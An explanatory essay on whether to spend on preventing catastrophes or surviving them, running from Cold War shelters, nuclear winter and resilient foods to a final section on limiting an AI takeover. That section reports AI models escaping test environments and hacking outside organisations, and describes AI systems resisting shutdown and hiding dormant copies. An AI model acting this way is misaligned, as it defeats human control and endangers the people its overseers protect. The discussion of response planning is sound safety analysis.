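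### Does protection weaken prevention in other fields?

Economists have a reason to expect that preparing to survive a war would weaken efforts to prevent one. In 1972 Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished spending that makes a loss less likely from spending that makes it smaller, and showed that doing more of one can reduce the incentive to do the other. In the Pentagon's main 1964 example, a war would have killed 147 million Americans without shelters and 101 million with them. Lowering the chance of war by one percentage point would save an average of 1.47 million lives without shelters, but only 1.01 million with them. Shelters would therefore reduce the value of prevention by 31 percent, although it would still be worth far more than the cost of any treaty.

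Whether people actually relax when they have protection is a question that researchers have tested elsewhere, with mixed results:

- In the PROUD trial (2016), English clinics randomly assigned 544 men at high risk of HIV to start taking preventive pills at once or a year later. The men knew which group they were in, so they could have become less careful. HIV infections were 86 percent lower among those who started at once, and other sexually transmitted infections were about equally common in both groups.
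- Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses, so it reduces the harm from a danger without making the danger less likely. Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee compared American states before and after they made it easier to obtain. They found more opioid-related emergency visits and no measurable fall in deaths. Daniel Rees and colleagues, studying similar laws, found that deaths fell by roughly 10 percent.
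- Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) told some of more than 650 Germans that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might partly offset global warming. Those people then spent more of their own money on reducing emissions than people who had not heard about it, apparently because the idea alarmed them.
- Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) told American adults about ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Some then saw climate change as less of a threat, which slightly lowered their support for cutting emissions.

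The German result resembles the reaction to shelters in 1961, when the proposed protection itself frightened people. The carbon dioxide result is closer to what critics of civil defense feared, but the effect was small. All these studies measured how individuals behave, whereas during the Cold War a few leaders decided whether to negotiate or go to war.

They give the critics a believable mechanism, but it is too weak to support their conclusion. In the 1964 example, complacency would have had to raise the chance of war by about 46 percent to cancel out the lives saved by full fallout shelters. The small program that Congress funded is very unlikely to have had an effect that large. A president who spent billions on shelters and told voters they were safe might have changed attitudes more, but no American president tried it.

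## What would the survivors have inherited?

The Pentagon's studies counted the Americans who would be alive soon after an attack. Shelters would have achieved less than that count suggests if many of those people then starved, and more if they rebuilt the country and raised children there. Planners in the 1960s expected the survivors to have enough food. By the mid-1980s, scientists thought smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests around the world, and hunger looked like a greater danger than fallout.

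### Kahn's postwar states

Herman Kahn objected to treating every nuclear war as the same catastrophe. In *On Thermonuclear War* he listed what he called "tragic but distinguishable postwar states":

| American deaths | Years until the economy recovers |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

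Kahn argued that if poor planning let deaths rise from 40 million to 80 million, the country would suffer a second disaster almost as bad as the first. In *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's work, John Wohlstetter (2010) writes that Kahn thought the public could hardly distinguish 2 million deaths from 100 million in the early 1950s, but had since learned to.

The round numbers in the table are illustrations, and they assume that the country could recover, which Eisenhower and Nixon disputed. Recovery takes about half a year per million deaths in the first row and only slightly longer per million in the last. The United States had about 180 million people in 1960, so the last row leaves one American in nine alive, and the economy still recovers. There may have been a death toll beyond which the country could not recover, but the table does not include one.

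Kahn also asked whether the survivors would envy the dead. He answered that human tragedy would increase greatly, but that most survivors and their descendants could still live normal and happy lives. To limit the harm from strontium-90, a component of fallout that collects in bones, he proposed that inspectors grade food by contamination. The cleanest food would go to children and pregnant women. The most contaminated food still fit to eat would go to people over 40 or 50, because he expected most of them to die of something else before they developed cancer.

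Later evidence partly supports him. Doctors have followed the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors for decades without finding a clear increase in inherited disease. But the food plan would have required laboratories, transport and a government that people obeyed, and a large attack might have destroyed all three.

### People without factories

Civil defense was meant to preserve the economy, institutions and values as well as lives, according to *The Effects of Nuclear War*. Fallout shelters directly protect only people. In the Department of Defense's 400-missile example, 37 percent of manufacturing would remain with or without shelters, but shelters would leave more survivors to share it. Manufacturing per survivor would be 123 percent of its prewar level without shelters and 71 percent with full fallout shelters.

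That is no reason to let people die. The 71 percent figure measures the value of the factories left standing, not whether they would have had the power, fuel and parts to operate. If output per person had fallen in the same proportion, Americans would have been about as well off as in the late 1940s, but shortages could have reduced output further.

The studies that predicted recovery assumed that survivors could solve such problems. RAND's 1958 study assumed an attack had destroyed some fifty of the largest metropolitan areas, and estimated that the rest of the country could rebuild them in about ten years. Kahn listed seven optimistic assumptions behind this kind of forecast. He assumed, for example, that survivors would clear the worst bottlenecks, that habits of work and thrift would last, and that officials would set workable radiation limits. The seventh was that any effects the study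 had neglected would prove unimportant.

Researchers studied some of the possible problems. The Stanford Research Institute (1968) treated the country as three interacting systems, economic, political and social, and identified 23 major institutions within them. But specialists who met in the late 1960s to discuss recovery generally thought that crippling problems with food, health or ecology were unlikely.

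Kahn's best precedent was the Soviet Union, which rebuilt within six years of the Second World War. As John Wohlstetter recounts, the Germans had occupied an area with 40 percent of Soviet people and industry, and the country had lost a third of its wealth. But the Soviets had moved many factories east ahead of the invasion, and they received American supplies during the war and took German machinery after it. A nuclear war would do in a day the damage that took the Germans years, and might leave no undamaged industrial power willing to help.

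*The Effects of Nuclear War* described recovery as a race in which survivors had to restore production before they used up their stocks of food, fuel and goods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that survivors need 100 units of goods a year and have 150 in stock. If production is 20 units in the first year and rises by 30 a year, the stock lasts through the third year and production passes 100 in the fourth. If production rises by only 20 a year, the survivors are 30 units short in the third year. Hungry people then work less, production falls, and the country may sink to what the report called the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages. A modest difference in the speed of repair could decide whether the country recovers or collapses, which is why Kahn's smooth table is misleading.

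The report expected few essential goods to run short at first. Medicine was the exception, because it spoils quickly and manufacturers made it only in cities. The harder problems were organizational:

- People would hesitate to leave home for work if looters might come.
- Employers would need money that workers trusted.
- Owners would hide their supplies from a government that might confiscate them, so officials could not find out what the country had left.

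Each failure would make the others worse. A hospital without medicine needs a factory, which needs workers, who need food and a reason to accept their pay. Even so, according to the report, a few million people could sustain a fairly modern economy under favorable circumstances. The report also assumed that the war would do no significant ecological damage.

### How burning cities could cause a famine

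Nuclear winter is severe cooling caused by smoke from a nuclear war. Scientists worked out the idea in the early 1980s, after most of the shelter and recovery studies. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, traces the steps:

1. The heat of the explosions ignites buildings, and the blast starts more fires. Where there is enough fuel, the fires may merge into a firestorm with a powerful column of rising air.
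2. The fires give off smoke containing soot, or black carbon, which absorbs sunlight.
3. Rain and settling soon remove soot from the lower atmosphere. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years, and sunlight heats it and lifts it higher.
4. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. Land cools quickly, rainfall declines and the ozone layer thins.
5. Frost and cool summers shorten the growing season, so crops yield less or fail.

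Food-exporting countries would then probably keep their food, and countries that import much of theirs would go hungry even if no weapon had hit them.

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from forest fires could cut summer noon sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by anywhere from half to more than 99 percent. The next year Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues included smoke from burning cities. The following table gives their main result and some later ones, as the National Academies reports them.

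| Study | War | Smoke or soot, in millions of metric tons | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turco and colleagues, 1983 | 5,000 megatons | 225 of smoke, about 30% of it soot | Up to about 35°C in continental interiors |
| National Research Council, 1985 | 6,500 megatons | 180 of smoke | 10–20°C within weeks |
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 of soot | 1.25°C, averaged over the world |
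| Reisner and colleagues, 2018 | A similar war | 0.20–0.24 of soot above 12 kilometers | Too small to detect |

The 1983 estimate was too cold partly because the model behind it represented the atmosphere as a single column of air. Scientists found less cooling when they used three-dimensional models, in which winds carry warmth from the oceans over the land. By 1986 some of these scientists were comparing the result to autumn. Crops were still in danger because a few cold nights at the wrong time can ruin a rice harvest. An international study that year concluded that the smoke could do more harm worldwide than the explosions.

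The 2007 and 2018 studies disagree mainly about step 3. In the 2018 study, Jon Reisner and his colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons design laboratory, estimated that less than a twentieth as much soot as in the 2007 study would reach the stratosphere. They do not dispute what 5 million tons of soot there would do, since in their own climate model that amount cooled the surface by as much as 2°C. But they modeled fires in a generic American suburb, which may hold much less fuel than the center of a large city.

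Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that university scientists have generally found severe cooling while scientists at the weapons laboratories have doubted it, and he blames the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons. Both groups may have motives, but measuring how high smoke rises would help more than examining them. According to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announces an October lecture by Brian Toon, one of the 1983 authors, nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings, and no federal agency has set up a research program.

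The National Academies did no modeling and gave no estimate of its own. It found the greatest uncertainty in the first and last steps of the chain, how cities would burn and how people would respond. Published estimates therefore range from almost no climate effect to a famine that kills most of humanity. The review article *Extinction of the human species* contrasts the Los Alamos results with estimates of more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia.

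The 5 billion figure is close to a worst case. It assumes that 4,400 weapons hit cities and industrial areas and send 150 million tons of soot into the stratosphere, and that all trade in food stops. The largest of the four wars the National Academies proposed for future research involves 2,000 warheads. If the amount of soot were proportional to the number of weapons, 2,000 warheads hitting cities would produce about 68 million tons, and less if some hit remote missile silos instead. But in the same models, 47 million tons would leave about 2.5 billion people without food, so a smaller war could still cause the worst famine in history.

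Ozone loss would also cause slower harm. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, with effects lasting a century.

### What nuclear winter did to the case for shelters

A fallout shelter protects people for the first weeks, and the food shortage would come later and last for years. In the long run, the number of survivors could not exceed the smaller of two numbers:

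long-term survivors ≤ min(people alive after the attack, people the food supply can support)

In the Pentagon's main 1964 example, 63 million Americans survive without shelters and 109 million with full fallout shelters. In the end, the shelters would save 46 million people if the country could feed 150 million, 17 million if it could feed 80 million, and nobody if it could feed only 60 million. In the 150-million-ton case, most countries could keep less than a quarter of their people alive through the second year once their stored food was gone. A quarter of the 1964 study's population is about 52 million, fewer than the 63 million who survive without shelters.

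Shelters remained more useful in an attack on missile silos and bases, because ground-level explosions far from cities produce a lot of fallout but comparatively little soot. Nuclear winter therefore weakened the case for shelters mainly in attacks on cities, where that case was already weaker.

It also made food more important. The government had stocked its public shelters with about 700 calories per person per day for two weeks. An adult needs the equivalent of about 210 kilograms of wheat a year, so 109 million survivors would need about 23 million metric tons. In 1961 the United States had a surplus of roughly 38 million tons of wheat, enough to feed them for about 20 months. That surplus could have made shelters far more useful if it had survived the attack and trains or trucks could still have delivered it.

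Stored food would help at first, but the cooling could last about a decade. The quickest source of more food is grain that farmers normally feed to animals. With 47 million tons of soot, the world could still feed everyone if people ate all of that grain, wasted nothing at home and shared food evenly among countries. The 2.5 billion people projected to go without food at that soot level would do so largely because trade had stopped.

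In the worst case, people would also need food that requires less sun or warmth. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether such foods could provide a balanced diet with 150 million tons of soot in the air. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could feed itself with frost-resistant crops if all its trade stopped. New Zealand is a favorable case because it has much farmland, few people and no obvious targets. In a country that had been attacked, new foods would depend on the same industry, transport and government that survivors were struggling to restore. The nutrition study lists the state of industry and trade among its main uncertainties.

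### Who would have been let in?

The 1961 quarrel over armed shelter owners was partly about what kind of society would survive. L. C. McHugh, the Jesuit who defended the owners, argued that if a person may use force to protect his life, he may also use it to protect a shelter his life depends on. McHugh considered it heroic to give up one's space out of love for a neighbor, but not a duty, and he called it "misguided charity" not to shoot someone who was forcing his way into a packed shelter.

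The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr accused him of "justifying murder," according to American Heritage. Billy Graham, the country's best-known evangelist, opposed home shelters too. Bishop Angus Dun objected that the people a ruined country would need most were the least likely to dig a private shelter with no room for their neighbors. Eisenhower said that if he were in a fine shelter without his family, he would walk out, because he would not want to face that kind of world.

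McHugh's argument is strongest when the shelter is full and one more person would endanger everyone inside. Others applied it much more broadly. A civil defense official in Riverside County, California, told residents to pack pistols to fight off refugees from Los Angeles. People who had driven away their neighbors would have needed those neighbors two weeks later to help guard homes, share tools and bring in a harvest.

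The critics had an even better argument against the policy that created the dilemma, which was that private shelters favored people with savings and a yard. Families in apartments could not build them, and in 1960 only about 38 percent of nonwhite households owned their homes, compared with about 64 percent of white households. Owners knew how their shelters looked to others, and builders reported that nearly all their customers wanted the work kept secret. One Milwaukee firm advertised unmarked trucks.

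Public shelters would have been fairer, as Time pointed out in early 1962, and much cheaper. The Pentagon's full program would have cost about $25 a space, while a prefabricated home shelter for a family of four cost about $500 a person. Some people would still have found the nearest shelter full, but far fewer would have had to choose between their neighbors and their children. Congress never paid for that program. It had its own secret bunker, finished in 1962 beneath a resort hotel in West Virginia, with beds for about 1,100 people.

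## How can spending on prevention and on survival be compared?

A dollar reduces expected loss more through prevention than through damage limitation if it cuts the chance of war by a larger percentage than it would cut the loss. The rule follows from the formula for expected loss, p × L. If a dollar of prevention lowers the chance of war by Δp, it lowers expected loss by Δp × L. If a dollar of protection lowers the loss by ΔL, it lowers expected loss by p × ΔL. Dividing both amounts by p × L shows that prevention is the better buy when

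Δp / p > ΔL / L

In the Department of Defense's 400-missile example of 1964, full fallout shelters cost $5.8 billion and reduce deaths from 147 million to 101 million, or by about 31 percent. If the chance of war is 10 percent, expected deaths fall from 14.7 million to 10.1 million. To reduce expected deaths by the same amount, $5.8 billion spent on prevention would have to lower the chance of war from 10 percent to about 6.9 percent. If the chance were 1 percent, prevention would have to lower it to about 0.69 percent, which is also a cut of about 31 percent.

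Ehrlich and Becker's work implies that shelters reduce the value of prevention, and the reverse is also true when prevention succeeds. If a treaty first halved the 10 percent risk, the shelters would save 2.3 million lives in expectation instead of 4.6 million. A legislator choosing between shelters and hospitals should take that drop into account. But it is no reason to prefer further prevention to shelters, because halving the risk a second time would also save only half as many lives as halving it the first time.

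### Is a private shelter a good buy?

The online essay *Don't build fallout shelters* argues that people who worry about nuclear war should try to make it less likely instead of building shelters for themselves. Prices from the early 1960s support this for anyone who cares about strangers' lives. Suppose a $2,000 prefabricated shelter raised each member of a family of four's chance of surviving a war by 22 percentage points, the same increase the full public program would have provided. With a 10 percent risk of war, the home shelter would save one life per $23,000, and the public program one per $1,300 or so. Prevention would save more lives per dollar than the home shelter if lowering the chance of war by one percentage point cost less than about $33 billion. That is more than twice the highest estimate of what the United States spent on strategic forces in 1962.

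A reader objected that the same reasoning would rule out fire insurance. The reader argued that a shelter's value is the difference between a war in which it works and one in which it fails, however bad both are compared with peace. The objection is fair for people who want to protect their own families, since giving $2,000 to prevention would barely change any one family's risk.

### Losses that survival cannot restore

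Suppose that deaths make up half of the total loss from a war, and the other half is something survivors could never restore, such as the country's government or its way of life. Shelters that cut deaths by 31 percent would cut the total loss by about 16 percent. Prevention at the same price could match that by lowering a 10 percent risk of war to just 8.4 percent. If deaths were a tenth of the loss, lowering the risk to 9.7 percent would be enough. Prevention has this advantage because avoiding a war avoids all of its losses, including those that shelters can't reduce.

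The split can change, however. If a country needs some minimum number of people to rebuild, saving lives may also save some of what seemed impossible to restore. The size of this effect matters most to people who care chiefly about humanity's long-term future, because they see the loss from a nuclear war mostly as the chance that civilization never recovers. For them, protection is valuable mainly if it makes recovery more likely.

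### Diminishing returns and uncertain effects

Whether the next dollar is better spent on prevention or survival can change as spending grows. This table applies the rule to each step of the 1964 shelter programs. The last column shows how low prevention would have to bring a 10 percent risk of war to match that step for the same money.

| Step | Added cost | Cut in remaining deaths | Matching risk of war |
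|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million fallout shelter spaces | $0.07 billion | 11% | 8.9% |
| Fallout shelters for everyone | $5.7 billion | 23% | 7.7% |
| Blast shelters in the 22 largest urban areas | $10.4 billion | 13% | 8.8% |
| Blast shelters in the 100 largest | $6.2 billion | 5% | 9.5% |

A prevention program costing $70 million would have had to cut the risk of war by about a tenth to match the first step. A program costing almost 90 times as much could have matched the last step with less than half that reduction. Prevention also has diminishing returns. The teletype link of 1963 cost much less than another fleet of missile submarines and may have reduced the risk of war more.

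Analysts could estimate the effect of shelters from physics and census data, but nobody could measure whether a treaty had lowered the chance of war from 10 percent to 6.9 percent. Kent's team compared ways of surviving a war with each other but not with ways of preventing it. A planner who funded only measures whose effects analysts could estimate would neglect prevention even if it did more good.

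The simple rule also treats all wars as equally destructive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 9 percent chance of a small war that kills 10 million people and a 1 percent chance of a large one that kills 150 million. Expected deaths are then 2.4 million. Halving the chance of the small war lowers the overall chance of war by 45 percent and expected deaths by 19 percent. Halving the chance of the large war lowers the overall chance by 5 percent and expected deaths by 31 percent. Where wars differ this much, a planner should compare percentage cuts in expected deaths rather than in the chance of war.

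Finally, either kind of spending can change the effect of the other. The Latecomer's *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible* adds the condition that reducing the probability of a war must not make its severity substantially worse, or vice versa. Critics of shelters feared that they would make war more likely. Governments may also react to private efforts. According to *Modelling risk responses*, a state that sees the risk of nuclear war fall may spend less on reducing it. Outsiders might then do more good by making the state's efforts more effective, for instance by improving the quality of the people working on them.

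### Three layers of defense

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, extended the same reasoning to three stages. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. A risk causes extinction only if it gets past all three:

chance of extinction = c × g × e

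Here c is the chance of a catastrophe, g is the chance that a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Suppose they are 10, 20 and 5 percent, which multiply to a 0.1 percent chance of extinction. Lowering c by four percentage points would cut the chance of extinction by 40 percent. Lowering g by four points would cut it by 20 percent, and lowering e by four points would cut it by 80 percent.

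Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which of the three chances a budget could halve the most times. If the same measure is applied to deaths instead of extinction, full fallout shelters would have provided about 0.54 halvings for $5.8 billion. Blast shelters in the 100 largest urban areas would have added 0.26 for another $16.6 billion. A chance close to 100 percent is often hard to halve. For example, a large asteroid that hit the Earth would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe whatever people did next, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food, and little on response.

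They conclude that a large budget should usually fund all three layers, because spending on each has diminishing returns. This argument is weaker for a small budget, which might run out before returns on the best layer fell below those on the others. They also left out interactions between layers, which were central to the Cold War dispute. They warn that resilience may fail against a deliberate attacker, human or machine, who can anticipate plans for survival.

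Their formula counts only extinction. Someone who also wants to avoid hundreds of millions of deaths should put more weight on prevention, because resilience helps only after a catastrophe has become global.

### The case for funding work after the first explosion

In *Philanthropy to the right of boom*, Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge, an organization that advises donors, applied the idea of layers to nuclear war. He divided projects into those that act before the first use of a nuclear weapon ("left of boom") and those that act after it ("right of boom"). The second group includes civil defense, emergency food, missile defense and ways to stop a small nuclear war from growing. Ruhl searched a database of peace and security grants and found that at most a thirtieth of the money went to right-of-boom projects. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert, told him that even that estimate seemed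 too high.

Most of that small share went to climate research. Of the about $13 million in grants that clearly counted toward it, nearly $8 million went to Rutgers University to study the effects of nuclear war. Governments also plan for what happens after a first nuclear strike, but Ruhl thought American military planners were mostly interested in how to fight.

He had two reasons for moving money to this work. First, most of the harm would come from the largest wars, so keeping a small war small could be almost as valuable as preventing it. Second, nobody knows which projects work, so donors should fund a mixture that includes some projects that would help if deterrence fails. He answered the objection that nuclear war could not be limited by saying that nobody knows, and that limiting a war might even be easier than preventing one. He was more concerned that this work could make war seem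 survivable, but he wanted research on that danger.

His point about large wars is the stronger of the two. Spreading money across both kinds of work makes total failure less likely, but it lowers expected deaths only if the neglected work offers cheap first steps, as marking existing shelter space did in 1964. A dollar added to work that receives a thirtieth of the money would be about thirty times as useful only if the two kinds of work were otherwise equally promising.

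A commenter on the forum version of *Philanthropy to the right of boom* argued that past spending understates future spending, because much more money would arrive once war had begun or seemed likely. That is plausible for food, which people would need for years, but less plausible for efforts to stop escalation, because escalation might take only hours.

### Resilient foods compared with AI safety

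*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) is the most ambitious attempt to compare protection from one catastrophe with prevention of another. It compares research and planning for resilient foods with research to make advanced AI safe. Resilient foods need little or no sunlight, so they could keep people alive through a nuclear winter. Examples include mushrooms, sugar made from plant fiber, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

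The researchers built two models. One drew partly on a survey of specialists in global catastrophes, and the other on the judgment of Anders Sandberg, one of the authors. Their average inputs for nuclear war were:

| Input | Survey model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years the work stays useful | 20 | about 75 |
| Yearly chance of a full US–Russian nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
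| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost in that war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the work would prevent | 30% | 20% |

In the survey model, the average expected loss from nuclear war over 20 years is about 5 percent of humanity's long-term potential. The researchers' estimates for AI also average about 5 percent, but over a century. Because the two expected losses are about equal, the interventions can be compared by the percentage of the loss each would prevent. The researchers assumed that resilient foods would prevent 30 percent of the loss from nuclear war for about $80 million. Doubling the amount of AI safety work would prevent only 3 percent of the loss from AI and would cost about $3 billion, for 500 more researchers at $6 million each.

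It is therefore unsurprising that resilient foods came out ahead. This table shows, for each model, how many times as cost-effective as AI safety they were on average, and the estimated probability that they were more cost-effective at all.

| Money spent on resilient foods | Survey model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar in 2022 | 400 times (98%) | 100 times (99%) |
| Average over the whole program | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
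| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times (84%) | 3 to 4 times (93%) |

Denkenberger and colleagues had to set three inputs in the survey model, or five in Sandberg's model, to pessimistic values at once to reverse the result for the next dollar. But they ran this test only on the largest advantages in the table. Much smaller changes to the inputs would reverse a sixfold advantage. They also stressed that uncertainty outside the models was very large.

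They did allow that a backup food supply might encourage larger arsenals. In the 1980s, the idea of nuclear winter raised the expected death toll of a war about tenfold, and arsenals shrank enough before the Cold War ended to reduce the damage by perhaps 10 percent. They inferred from this that resilient foods would lose about 1 percent of their benefit, and used 4 percent in one model and 0.4 percent in the other. One episode is weak evidence for this, especially since arsenals also shrank for other reasons. *Should we be spending no less on alternate foods* gives a better reason to expect a small effect. Attackers could still kill half of an enemy's population, so backup food would leave deterrence intact, whereas missile defense might not.

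The survey is a weak foundation. Only 8 of 32 specialists replied, and four of them were affiliated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes resilient foods and ran the survey. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published three evaluations of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* together with the researchers' replies. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, made the most damaging criticisms:

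- The study never compared resilient foods with doing nothing, so they could look good merely because the case for AI safety looked poor.
- About $86 million seemed absurdly little for removing so much of the harm of a nuclear war. The researchers agreed that their cost was probably too low.
- The first dollars might achieve nothing if the foods became useful only once the research was complete. The researchers replied that cheap early work could still improve the chance of success.

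According to David Reinstein's *Unjournal's 1st eval is up* (2023), Bates found the paper unusually important but thought it was too early to move money from AI safety on this evidence alone.

An outside estimate supports his caution. Marie Buhl's *Speedrun demonstrate the ability to rapidly scale food* estimated that pilot projects could lower existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss) by 0.01 percentage points for about $260 million, with a range from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. Buhl called the estimate extremely rough. The ranges in the 2022 study imply that a similar reduction would cost $50,000 to $50 million through resilient foods in the survey model, and $10 million to $5 billion through AI safety. Buhl's central figure is well inside the range for AI safety, so it gives resilient foods no clear advantage.

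Such results can depend heavily on a single choice of method. CEARCH, a charity research group, calculated that a pilot study of one resilient food would do about 14 times as much good per dollar as a leading global health charity. When a commenter on *Intermediate report on abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios* changed only how three estimates of the chance of nuclear winter were averaged, the figure fell to about 2.5.

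The problem that should get the next dollar may not be the one that should get the most money overall. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues similarly studied preparation for a collapse of industry. They were 50 to 88 percent confident that spending about $40 million on such preparation would do more good than spending the same amount on AI safety. But they considered AI safety the more important problem and concluded that it should receive more money in total.

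## What has been proposed to limit the harm of an AI takeover?

Researchers have proposed two kinds of preparation for an AI takeover. One would help people stop an attempt already under way, for instance by shutting down data centers or the power grid, and survive the resulting damage. The other would influence how AI systems treated people after a successful takeover. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people, and he thinks neither survival nor extinction is certain. Most proposals for improving the odds of survival exist only in essays, and researchers have tested very little of what they propose.

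### Why some researchers expect a takeover

Many future AI systems will probably behave as though they have goals. Researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. If systems' goals conflict with people's interests, the systems may prefer a world they fully control, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). People can correct a system while they can spot its bad behavior, but they will lose that ability as systems surpass them. Researchers have not agreed on a way to keep such systems under control.

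*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a misaligned system would only have to plan well to be dangerous, even if it were not conscious. It also quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

Some AI systems have already escaped test environments. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the internet during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. These incidents are better evidence that AI systems can escape than that they seek power.

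### Stopping an attempt before it succeeds

People might still be able to reverse an attempted takeover, but by definition they could not use force to reverse a completed one. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its plan on a similar distinction. When AI systems operate outside anyone's control, regaining it would be either "extremely costly" or "impossible". Governments need a response plan for the first kind of case. No response would help in the second, so the only useful work is done beforehand, to make regaining control possible, even if still extremely costly.

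He also separates accidents from attacks. If many AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit breakers could disconnect them, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. A system that deliberately resists control would adapt to such measures, so officials would have to escalate and keep each step in place until they were sure it had worked. He describes three levels of escalation:

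- Class 0 stays within a single data center. Officials watch the system more closely and isolate it.
- Class 1 shuts down groups of data centers, cuts networks and disables robots.
- Class 2 shuts down power and industrial production, and accepts catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

Containing an AI system would not be enough, because it might have left dormant copies on other devices that could start running again when the networks came back. Officials would therefore have to eliminate the threat before restoring anything, and the safest way might be to replace the hardware.

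A Class 2 shutdown could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it would kill 200 million people and that a takeover would kill four billion on average. The shutdown would save lives only if it lowered the chance of a takeover by more than five percentage points. If stored food and backup water supplies cut the deaths from the shutdown to 40 million, it would only need to lower the chance by more than one point. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare for the effects of their own emergency measures. He thinks this would make leaders more willing to use those measures, and would give an AI system considering a takeover more reason to expect leaders to use them.

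His other form of resilience would close off routes to an irreversible takeover. For example, robots could stop working unless hardware under human control regularly authorized them, and power stations could keep physical switches that no software can override. These safeguards rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a system far more capable than people could not get around. For them to work, engineers would have to find nearly all the important routes, most countries would have to adopt the safeguards, and the people who control them would have to resist persuasion or deception by the AI system.

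Gruetzemacher calls resilience more politically tractable than slowing AI development, which is plausible for food stocks but less so for a worldwide rule on robot hardware. The hardest part of his plan is deciding to use Class 2. He says this decision requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real, but he doubts officials could reach that confidence quickly, and he leaves methods of detection and verification to later work.

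Others have called for a broader revival of civil defense. George Franco, a retired Army Special Forces officer, wrote in *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that the most pressing danger was a devastating cyberattack carried out with AI. The United States usually handles disasters by sending help from unaffected regions. Such an attack could hit many regions at once, so communities would have to look after themselves.

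Franco recommends local stocks of food, fuel and medicine, home batteries, and hospitals that can treat mass casualties while their computers are failing. He also wants industry to keep manual backups. He suggests that poor planning for a manual shutdown and restart may have worsened the 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline, which disrupted fuel supplies to the East Coast. These measures would help in an attack by a person or an AI system, and would also make a Class 2 shutdown less deadly. They would do little against an AI system that already had complete control and was trying to kill people.

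### How many people would a takeover kill?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that if an AI takeover were completed, about 50 percent of people would die on average and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 percent. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

He assumes that AI systems with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of industrial growth, for example by boiling the oceans with waste heat. But he thinks sparing people would take very few resources. The systems could put them in shelters, which would probably delay industrial growth by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. A delay that short would reduce the resources the systems could eventually use in space by well under a billionth.

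A very weak motive might therefore be enough. Greenblatt suggests that AI systems might care a little about people, or that someone else, such as aliens they met later, might reward them for keeping people alive. He includes rewards through "acausal trade", in which parties that cannot communicate still cooperate because each predicts what the other would do.

He puts the chance of at least a weak motive at about 85 percent. There is then roughly a 20 percent chance that it would not be enough, because the systems were impatient, were racing one another, or never got around to acting on it. That leaves about a 70 percent chance that a weak motive exists and suffices. The possibility of a stronger motive, or of slower industrial growth, raises the chance that most people survive this stage to about 75 percent. He then adds two other causes of death:

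| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider effect |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| AI systems that want to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The estimates in the last row assume that industrial growth has not already caused extinction. The three causes together give about a 25 percent chance of extinction. In the other 75 percent of cases, about 35 percent of people die, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points to the average share of people who die.

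### Would a little concern be enough?

The main objection is that an AI system could care slightly about people and still spend nothing on them. One commenter on the notes compared this to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples.

A billionth of the universe is also a lot. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* cites an estimate that about four billion galaxies are within reach, so a billionth of them would be four galaxies. A system might choose everything it could build from four galaxies over people.

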